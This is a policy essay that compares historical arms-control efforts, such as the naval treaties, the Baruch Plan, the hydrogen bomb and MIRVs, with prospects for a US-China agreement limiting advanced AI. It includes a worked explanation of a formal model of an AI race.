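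In return, Katō got an agreement that the United States and Britain would not expand their fortified bases in much of the western Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this left Japan dominant in its own region. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, thought Congress would never pay for those bases anyway.

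The bargain resembles the first row of the table, because all sides expected the United States to win a race. It held for more than a decade, although many Japanese officers hated it. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, Vice Admiral Katō Kanji shouted through tears that war with America had begun. The navies also moved their competition to cruisers, whose numbers were not limited until a second agreement in 1930.

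In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which expired two years later. At a last conference in London, Japan demanded a "common upper limit", the same maximum for every navy. The chief American delegate, Norman Davis, rejected it in January 1936. American officials argued that equal fleets would not give equal security, because the United States had two oceans to defend. Japan's spokesman blamed the breakdown on the other powers' "adamant opposition", according to the Press Association's *JAPAN WITHDRAWS*. An offer of equality would probably not have saved the treaty, because by then the Japanese navy wanted freedom to build and was designing the *Yamato* class, which would be the most powerful battleships in the world.

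Costlow argues that the treaty mostly confirmed cuts that governments had already decided to make. Katō did say that Japan had no chance of building its planned fleet, but without a treaty, each government would have had to cut without knowing whether the others would follow. Costlow argues more convincingly that the United States and Britain rearmed slowly in the 1930s because they hoped for further agreements, so in 1941 Japan saw a brief opportunity to strike before American shipyards overtook it. But the treaty's limits were only part of the problem, because Congress had not paid for all the ships the treaty allowed.

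### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only state with atomic bombs and had about nine. Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed as a delegate to the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs in the final stage, once the controls were working, and no state would be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

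The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order, with states first banning the bomb and destroying existing ones within three months, then discussing inspection. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs, whereas the United States would have had to disarm under Gromyko's plan without knowing whether anyone else was building them. Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure others could not arm.

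In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, and it went no further.

A more generous American offer would have tested Stalin's intentions, but it probably would not have produced a treaty. He had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and his spies had obtained the American design. The two governments also disagreed about how long the American monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949.

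### The hydrogen bomb

That test revived an American proposal for a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses that explosion to fuse light ones, and its power has no clear upper limit. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build one. None of the eight members present supported the programme, and six wanted the United States to set an example by renouncing the weapon, because they thought it could become an instrument of genocide.

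The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi instead proposed that the United States invite other states to join a conditional pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. If a state broke the pledge, others could probably detect its test from outside, as American aircraft had just detected the Soviet explosion by collecting radioactive dust. The United States could then retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs. The pledge therefore needed no inspectors and did not leave the United States defenceless, though secret work could go undetected until a test.

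Truman's advisers told him that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb, and on 31 January 1950 he announced that American work on the weapon would continue. His government never proposed to Moscow a mutual pledge not to develop it. In 1952 another group of advisers urged the government to postpone the first test and seek a ban on such tests. The United States carried out the test on 1 November, three days before a presidential election.

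| Date | Test |
|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | First American hydrogen device, about 10 megatons, too large to use as a weapon |
| 12 August 1953 | First Soviet bomb to use fusion, about 0.4 megatons |
| 1 March 1954 | American hydrogen bomb of a design that aircraft could carry, 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | First full Soviet hydrogen bomb, about 1.6 megatons |

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could safely have delayed developing the hydrogen bomb. By the end of 1952 it had about 800 atomic bombs to the Soviet Union's 50 or so, and it could have resumed work as soon as it detected a Soviet test. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bombs, wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and carried on. A pledge would therefore probably have failed, at least while Stalin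 lived. By York's argument, though, seeking one would have carried little risk, so it was a mistake not to ask, even if the answer was likely to be no.

The case also shows that rough equality is not enough to produce an agreement. In 1949 neither side had a hydrogen bomb, the weapon Fermi and Rabi wanted to limit, but they reached no agreement because each expected the other to build one.

### Several warheads on one missile

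In August 1968 the United States began flight-testing missiles that could each send several warheads to different targets, a technology known as MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). The Soviet Union did not test its own until 1973.

MIRVs make a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use up its whole force to destroy half of the enemy's. With ten, it could attack all 1,000 silos using 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve.

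In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge a mutual halt to the deployment of new strategic weapons. The Nixon administration then offered the Soviet Union a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, but not on producing them, and insisted on inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow always refused. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing. The American offer would have kept the Soviet Union from doing tests that the United States had already done, while the Soviet offer would have let the Soviets catch up. Neither government tried hard to find a compromise. The United States began deploying MIRVs that June.

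The American lead lasted about five years. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads. The Soviet Union eventually had 308 SS-18s, its largest missiles, with up to ten warheads each, enough to aim three at every American Minuteman silo. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser, said he wished he had thought more carefully about a world with MIRVs. The United States spent much of the next two decades trying to negotiate these missiles away.

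A ban on MIRV flight tests was probably the best chance for an agreement that either government missed. Each side could observe the other's tests from outside its territory with radar and other sensors, so a ban would not have needed inspectors, and no military would have trusted an untested MIRV. The Soviet Union might still have objected that the United States had tested first. The chance was greatest before mid-1969, while the Americans had done few tests.

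### The limits of 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972 that appear to support the parity claim. The ABM Treaty gave each side the same allowance of missile defences, and the interim agreement froze the two missile forces at what Cameron describes as approximate parity. The freeze allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States only 1,054, but the United States had more bombers and, thanks to MIRVs, more than twice as many warheads. Each side could accept being behind on one measure because it was ahead on another.

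The agreement on missile defences was less even-handed in intent. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows from American records that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, expected American electronics eventually to produce much better defences than the Soviet Union could build. But in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping Safeguard, the planned American system. Laird and Packard then supported strict limits, to hold Soviet defences to the level that Congress would fund for American ones.

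When Congress seemed readier to pay, American negotiators asked for four American missile-defence sites to one Soviet site, and later retreated to two for one. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers, and the ABM Treaty allowed two sites each. It also permitted research and let either country withdraw, which Laird and Packard's side had wanted so that the United States could build better defences later.

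Two sides that both expect to do well in the long run can therefore still agree to a limit, if each thinks it will benefit from the limit for the next few years and the agreement allows withdrawal. Such an agreement is less likely to last, and the United States did eventually withdraw.

Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, doubts the claim, common among supporters of a tough approach, that Safeguard made the Soviet Union agree to terms. Woolf's reasons are that Soviet leaders could see how weak its support in Congress was and were themselves worried about the cost of missile defences. Parity became a political demand in Washington as well after 1972, when Congress passed a resolution asking that no future treaty leave the United States with lower numbers than the Soviet Union.

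### How far ahead is the United States?

In 2026, Chris McGuire, a former American official who worked on AI and arms control, put China eight months behind in AI. He also wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the hacking ability of leading models was doubling every four months, so an eight-month lead would mean a fourfold advantage in hacking ability. According to China Books Review, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected Chinese and open-source developers to match Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, within six to twelve months.

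The gap in compute is larger, but its size depends on what one counts. McGuire expected China to produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Chinese developers also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, includes chips from all these sources and estimates the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms.

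| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let China rent American compute through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce strict controls on chips and rentals | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict chip controls would make a large difference in 2027, but by 2030 Chinese chip factories could matter as much as American policy. If those factories grow quickly, the United States will have more bargaining power from chips in the next year or two than later. Governments cannot know in advance how quickly the factories will grow, and they have strong reasons to disagree about it.

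American policy has also been inconsistent. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). It did not use the deal to obtain any limit on Chinese AI. That December it approved sales of Nvidia's more capable H200, but in November 2026 it stopped Chinese developers from renting American chips in overseas data centres.

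### Widen the lead first?

McGuire wants the United States to close the gaps in its export controls before it seeks a serious agreement. He thinks this could extend the American lead to 18 to 24 months. In his view, China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on itself in return for even modest limits on the United States, and would fear being caught cheating. He expects little from talks before then. At the only official AI dialogue under President Biden, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

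This plan tries to move the rivals from the second row of the first table to the first row by persuading China that it will not catch up. Japan's decision in 1921 shows that a country can be led to negotiate by the belief that it will stay behind. But the United States was offering to scrap its own unfinished battleships at the time. An American president with a two-year lead in AI might see little reason to limit American models, just as Nixon's government saw little reason to give up MIRVs.

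The Cold War record only partly supports McGuire. Woolf notes that the Soviet Union walked out of talks in 1983, when the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe, and that the treaties of 1987 and 1991 owed at least as much to Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power. Her clearest example of a deal negotiated from a position of strength is START II, which a weakened Russia signed in 1993. It would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but it never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002.

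Widening the lead also has dangers. China Books Review warns that China's incentive for sabotage grows the further behind it believes it is. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips and end its dependence on American ones. Nvidia made money from selling chips to China, but Rhodium Group's figures show that the growth of Chinese production is a serious uncertainty.

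### Trading chips for limits

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow down if the agreement keeps it permanently in second place. They therefore propose that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI progress to win limits on both countries. Chip controls are the obvious way to do this. Unlike McGuire's plan, theirs treats the American advantage as something to trade away.

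The Washington Naval Conference is a precedent for combining a threat with an offer. President Warren Harding planned to talk "sweetly and patiently" to the other naval powers and to outbuild them if they refused to agree to limits. This method works only if the other side believes both the threat and the promise to lift it. China has reason to doubt both, because it has seen the United States loosen its chip controls for money and tighten them again within a year. And if the United States sold China a large number of chips in return for limits and the deal collapsed, the chips would keep working and the United States could not take them back.

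China Books Review suggests a smaller exchange while China is behind. When a new model is clearly better than the previous state of the art, its developer would hold it back while others repaired their software, and China would promise to do the same if it took the lead. Meanwhile, Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos to search the software of some important Chinese firms for flaws. China would benefit immediately, and neither side would have to settle who may be ahead.

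### The case against signing anything

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms, but no binding limits. It warns that an agreement can hurt a state that keeps it. A rival may leave openly and start building while the others are still organised around the old limits, as Japan did in the 1930s, or stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

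Both dangers are real, but neither example justifies refusing every agreement. Japan gave two years' notice, which its rivals could have used to build more ships. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections. R Street adds that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Compute is a rough equivalent for large training runs, but it becomes less accurate as algorithms improve.

A commentary from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) goes further and argues that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. According to the commentary, American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. McGuire expects China to reject any meaningful limit on itself. Both views could be right if China wants a treaty that would slow only the United States. That possibility is a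 good reason for the United States to insist on limits that inspectors can check in China, and to sign nothing if China refuses them.

### How China sees arms control

Chinese officials and scholars often make the same accusation in reverse. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation in which a counterpart in Beijing, told how the superpowers had slowly built up nuclear coordination, replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

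American proposals to slow down have met the same suspicion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI models, and said that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that the United States should work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) replied that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China. Amodei may be sincere about safety, but his plan would keep China behind, so the Chinese objection is more than propaganda.

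The form of a limit could matter as much as its strictness. Suppose China is eight months behind. If both countries slow to half their present speed, the gap in capability stays the same and China needs sixteen months to cover it. If both instead stop at a fixed ceiling, China reaches it eight months after the United States, and the two are then equal. The leader therefore does better under a speed limit, and the follower under a ceiling. An American president would accept a ceiling only if they feared the models above it more than China catching up.

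## How advanced AI differs from the weapons states gave up

Past arms treaties limited objects that governments bought mainly for war. A commentary from the National Institute for Public Policy calls it a "category error" to treat AI the same way. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that countries compete over the chips, factories and skilled people behind it, not over weapons that inspectors could count and limit. If so, past limits on warships and missiles may be a poor guide to AI. But some of the differences make restraint easier, and several make it easier in some ways and harder in others.

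### Civilian value at every step

A power company can run a reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that this lets inspectors tell peaceful nuclear work from military work, and that AI allows no such distinction. A model that helps scientists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. A state that gave up AI altogether would also lose its civilian benefits, while no state lost civilian benefits by giving up the neutron bomb.

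Civilian value also gives negotiators something to offer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members help with nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a similar proposal, "Chips for Peace", which would share the benefits of AI with states that regulate it and restrict the chip supplies of states that stay out.

AI developers also earn money long before they reach their final goal. Suppose a weapon takes six years to build, costs 10 a year and is worth 100 if it works. A government that puts the chance of success at one half would spend 60 for an expected value of 50, so it drops the project. An AI developer that has the same costs but earns 12 a year from its current models makes a profit every year, so doubts about reaching the final goal give it no financial reason to stop.

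Because AI improves gradually, states give up less by accepting a partial limit. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI's value rises with its performance, whereas even a crude first bomb transforms a country's position. The article treats this difference as a reason not to copy nuclear treaties, but it also means that a country could stop at an agreed level of AI and keep the full value of its existing models, while a state that stops just short of its first bomb has no nuclear weapon. This advantage would disappear if the next model suddenly brought a lasting lead, which the article acknowledges superintelligence might do.

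### Companies as builders

Companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. A government cannot cancel a company's project as it would its own, but it can pass laws that bind companies on its territory, and companies have less power to resist than an army does. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and Klyman and Piliero suggest the same rule for AI.

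Company leaders sometimes ask for restraint. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September 2026, he warned that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed about the incentives but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public, so Amodei had a great deal of money at stake in how any slowdown worked.

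In the 1970s, biologists who feared that modified microorganisms might cause cancer paused some of their genetic experiments. Researchers in universities and industry observed the pause until participants at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, attributes the pause's success to a small community with shared norms and a narrow, technical question about safety. A 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models did not lead to one, and Vermeer notes that many signatories ignored it. AI developers disagree more about the danger than the biologists did, and they stand to make more money from their work.

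### Fast change and easy copying

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) identifies the speed at which AI spreads as its key difference from nuclear technology and calls for rules that work at "software speed". Treaties have rarely worked that fast. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, notes that ten years passed between the first large gas attack and the Geneva Protocol, and 23 between Hiroshima and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments had seen what both weapons did before they reached these agreements, but with advanced AI they might have to agree before anyone uses the dangerous system.

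Armed forces may take longer to depend on AI than companies take to improve it. American electrification did not take off until the 1920s, four decades after the light bulb and the dynamo, according to a study excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals. The US Navy needed about fifteen years to integrate radio, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. A similar delay would give governments time to limit some military uses of AI before commanders rely on them. The war in Ukraine suggests, however, that armies under attack adopt new technology much faster.

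A state that deleted an AI model could not prove that it had kept no copy. When South Africa dismantled its bombs, by contrast, inspectors could compare the remaining uranium with production records. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A hidden copy would also need little hardware. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it.

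Barnett, who works at MIRI, sorts the ways governments could lose control of AI by how easily they could regain it. A state that refuses inspectors can later admit them, and a government can reduce the influence of AI companies, but Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse algorithmic progress or the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. These judgements suggest that if a state built advanced AI and then gave it up, as South Africa did with its nuclear weapons, its rivals would be far less reassured.

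### A few chip suppliers

The concentration of chip manufacturing makes restraint easier. AI Frontiers questions whether it makes chips comparable to uranium, because smugglers already get advanced chips into China and Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own. But Lamberth and Scharre point out that restricting compute can work even if some chips leak, because anyone training a leading model needs so many of them.

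How long developers will need so many chips matters more. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in compute needs, which is the lowest of the estimates that Barnett reports. The highest is sixtyfold, and at that rate a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take only 100 in less than two years. Uranium has stayed important because every nuclear bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium.

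### Danger to the builder

Some past weapons endangered their users, as when British gas blew back over British troops at Loos, but armies could usually manage the danger. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could harm its developer along with everyone else. Dasdan argues that this risk gives even the likely winner of an AI race a reason to prefer mutual restraint. He adds that no one knows who will win, and that rivals might soon copy or steal the winning system.

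A danger of this kind can make restraint attractive even without a treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although private companies sold them at a profit. In a 2007 comparison of environmental agreements excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals, Cass Sunstein argued that complying with the protocol was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did. This was not true of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which the United States opposed.

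Restraint on AI would follow the Montreal pattern only if governments believed the danger was large and close. Dasdan admits that they may discount it. They may also trust their own developers to avoid it. Amodei wrote in his second essay that how dangerous AI turns out to be is largely up to its developers and the societies that govern it. A government that believes this, and thinks its own developers are the most careful, could conclude that the safest course is to build advanced AI first.

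### Eight dimensions compared

Dasdan's working paper, first posted in December 2025 and revised in November 2026, compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions. He uses "AI" to mean systems near or above human-level general intelligence.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
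| Convergence of military and economic motives | Mainly military, though with a large civilian industry | Mainly military, though with a civilian power sector | Both motives push together |
| Separating civilian from military work | Limited | Limited, but enrichment is partly observable | Impossible |
| Verification | Inspections for chemical weapons, none for biological | Observable materials | Difficult, but large-scale compute is partly observable |
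| Cost to reputation | High | Mixed, since the bomb also brings prestige | Low, since AI brings prestige |
| Substitutes | Yes | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High for the best models, lower for copying and using them |
| Time available | Decades before a comprehensive treaty | Decades before a comprehensive treaty | Possibly less (a conjecture) |

Dasdan concludes that conditions for AI are worse on most dimensions. He says the ratings are his own qualitative assessment, not a measured ranking.

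The table is a useful list of obstacles, but it makes the case look stronger than it is. The first three rows largely reflect AI's value to civilians, so the table counts one difference three times. It has no row for danger to the builder, although Dasdan discusses this elsewhere. He also compares AI only with weapons on which states achieved substantial cooperation. Without failed restrictions, such as the rules on submarines and bombing, the table cannot show which dimensions decide the outcome. It also counts biological weapons as a relative success, even though the Soviet Union secretly built a huge arsenal of them.

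### What the nuclear analogy is good for

Hatz takes a more favourable view of historical comparison after reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the works acknowledge the differences between the two technologies, but Hatz finds that they use the nuclear case in ways that don't require close similarity. They draw concepts from it, such as the deterrence theory behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. The nuclear case also makes bold proposals for AI easier to discuss, because governments once seriously discussed international ownership of uranium mines.

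This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but a weaker reason to base predictions about AI on it. A concept borrowed from nuclear history still has to fit the facts about AI, and critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction doubt that this one does. Warnings from that history also depend on some similarity between the two cases. For example, the Baruch Plan's failure is a lesson for American negotiators only if China would object to a frozen American lead for much the same reasons Stalin did.

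Vermeer, writing for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering to avoid relying on one analogy. He chose these four partly because influential people were already proposing to copy their rules for AI, and partly because they differ so much from one another. He asks whether each poses serious risks, has civilian and military uses, has high barriers to entry, and depends on physical things that governments can control.

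The best model for governing AI depends on how it develops. If it is dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, nuclear institutions are a reasonable guide. If it poses little danger, governments could leave most rules to technical bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap, Vermeer prefers the cooperation between scientists and public bodies that followed Asilomar. He warns against repeating the American attempt to control encryption, in which export rules failed to stop the spread of software and put security in conflict with commerce.

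As of late 2026, the strongest AI models are expensive to train, but people can download slightly weaker ones and run them on modest hardware. Nuclear institutions may therefore be a useful guide to controlling the next large training run, but a poor guide to controlling models that are already public.

### Electricity or a weapons programme?

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare AI with. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likens it to the combustion engine or electricity. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* suggests comparing artificial general intelligence with earlier information technologies instead of nuclear or chemical weapons. Both comparisons treat AI as a whole.

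Lamberth and Scharre accept that banning all AI would be like nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". But those states did regulate particular products of industry, including submarines, aircraft and poison gas. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 likewise limited battleships without limiting steel or steam turbines. The submarine rules failed because they were dangerous to obey, not because governments could not define a submarine. A submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship was vulnerable even to light guns.

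| What one compares | A similar past case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a whole | Electricity | States adopted it |
| Models anyone can download | Encryption software | American export controls failed to contain it |
| AI that orders a nuclear launch | Blinding lasers | States banned a narrow use that few of them needed |
| One very large training run | A nuclear weapons programme | Many states stopped, but the leading powers did not |

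Dasdan's ratings also depend on whether they are applied to AI as a whole or to a specific use or activity. AI that orders a nuclear launch has no economic value, leaders can make the decision themselves, and a government that delegated it to AI would be more likely to attract alarm than prestige. Verification remains just as hard, however. A training run on 100,000 chips has very high barriers to entry and is fairly visible, but the resulting model may be extremely valuable.

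Governments can also limit how a technology is used without limiting the technology itself. Klyman and Piliero cite the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships operating close together. In 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, although neither country gave up its ability to hack. American officials later accused China of breaking that promise.

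### What a few cases can say about probability

Suppose historians found ten past technologies that closely resembled advanced AI, and states had held back from four of them. If these were independent cases drawn at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate of restraint would run from about 12 to 74 per cent. The real evidence is even weaker, because scholars choose cases that are famous or instructive and overlook many quiet decisions not to build something. States' decisions also influence one another, as Argentina's nuclear choices influenced Brazil's.

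A run of failures also proves less than it seems to. Suppose states could have forgone steam power, electricity and the computer, but took up all three. Even if the chance of forgoing each had been 63 per cent, states would still have taken up all three about one time in twenty. Nobody thinks the chance was that high, but they base that on how useful engines and computers are, since three cases aren't enough to rule it out.

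The choice of reference class, the group of cases used to calculate a rate, can affect a forecast more than the calculation itself. By Maas's broad count, about seven in ten of the states that undertook or considered nuclear weapons programmes stopped short of a bomb, but both Cold War superpowers built one. The United States and China resemble those superpowers in their wealth and rivalry, while a country that rents foreign chips is more like South Korea in the 1970s. No statistical rule can determine which resemblance matters most.

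Vermeer quotes Maas's remark that half the lessons of history are wrong, "but we don't know which half". We also cannot learn from history what would have happened if a government had chosen differently. Hatz warns that the most relevant comparison may change faster than scholars can study it.

Past cases are better evidence of why states give up weapons than of how often they do. A single well-documented case can show that restraint is possible and what made it possible. Swedish officers turned against nuclear weapons partly because they would have taken money from aircraft. That cause is mostly missing from AI, because private investors fund most of its development, so training a larger model takes little money from an air force's aircraft.

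## Whether an AI arms race is inevitable

People who call an AI arms race inevitable usually make three claims: that the United States and China are already racing, that neither can safely stop alone, and that no agreement can stop them both. One can be true while the others are false. In 1921 the naval powers were racing and no navy wanted to stop alone, but an agreement stopped their battleship programmes the next year.

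### The case for each claim

American leaders say openly that a race is under way. President Trump said in July 2025 that "America is the country that started the AI race" and promised to win it (Axios, *AI's global race in the dark*, 2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a later version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled humans at most mental tasks. The historian Niall Ferguson sees "two barely controlled AI races", one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and finds in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that only money and physical limits hold them back.

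The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a one-sided moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage and the institute's main example, a plan announced by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with more than $53 billion of investment. Companies reason the same way. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in *The AI Race*.

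Sean Durns, a foreign affairs analyst, argues in the Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China* that no AI agreement with China would work. He calls it "naive to trust China to keep the terms of an armistice" on such a valuable technology. He adds that the United States could not count on catching violations, because China broke up much of the American spy network there from about 2010. He also thinks elected officials who sign an agreement are reluctant to admit it has failed.

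Satellites and chip records can reveal large secret sites, though Durns is right that the loss of spies would make small ones harder to find. He is also arguing against a general "stand down" on AI, which is much broader than a limit on the largest training runs. In University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that nobody will slow down but still expect some agreements. They describe the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which Washington fears that China will catch up and Beijing fears falling further behind. They think both governments want to contain cyber incidents caused by AI before these spread through shared software, and could cooperate on that without trusting each other.

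### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, assumes that several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and that caution slows a team down.

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

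Some Americans expressed an enmity as extreme as 1 during the Cold War, when they said they would rather be "dead than Red". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, warn that officials might similarly accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a number *µ*. Differences in skill usually decide who wins when *µ* is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when *µ* is small.

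Suppose there are two teams, *e* and *µ* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.008. The cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by about 0.005, since it wins about half the time. The team therefore benefits from the cut, and the other team has the same reason to make one. The gain from each further cut shrinks as safety falls, until at a level of 0.5 it only equals the loss. Both teams stop there, and the winner's AI causes a disaster half the time.

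With *n* teams, the safety level in this case is the smaller of *µ*/(*en*) and 1. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster, with *µ* = 1 except in the last row.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
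| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, skill matters more (*µ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in these examples, while lower enmity and a larger role for skill make it safer. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race also becomes more dangerous when everyone knows every team's capability. The leading team can then be only as careful as its lead allows. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If it chose a safety level above 0.3, the second team could overtake it by taking a bigger risk, and would do so because it has nothing to lose. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader could choose a level of 0.6. Two teams that know they are equally capable take no precautions.

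AI companies publish test scores for their systems, so they know a good deal about how close their competitors are. That puts them nearer to the right-hand column than the left. Inspectors might add to this knowledge, which would be dangerous if the race continued. But governments would admit inspectors to check compliance with a limit, and the race model includes neither limits nor an option to stop. Because the model assumes a race, it cannot show that one is inevitable. In the model, the danger of a race can range from zero to more than four in five, depending on the number of teams, their hostility and what they know.

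### When the winner loses too

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a careless winner could destroy everything, but that every team must still compete. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, questions whether racing is in anyone's interest. She wrote in TIME in 2023 that one side could in theory get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but that with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by walking carefully, but one person starts to sprint because he thinks Bob might sprint and would do it less safely.

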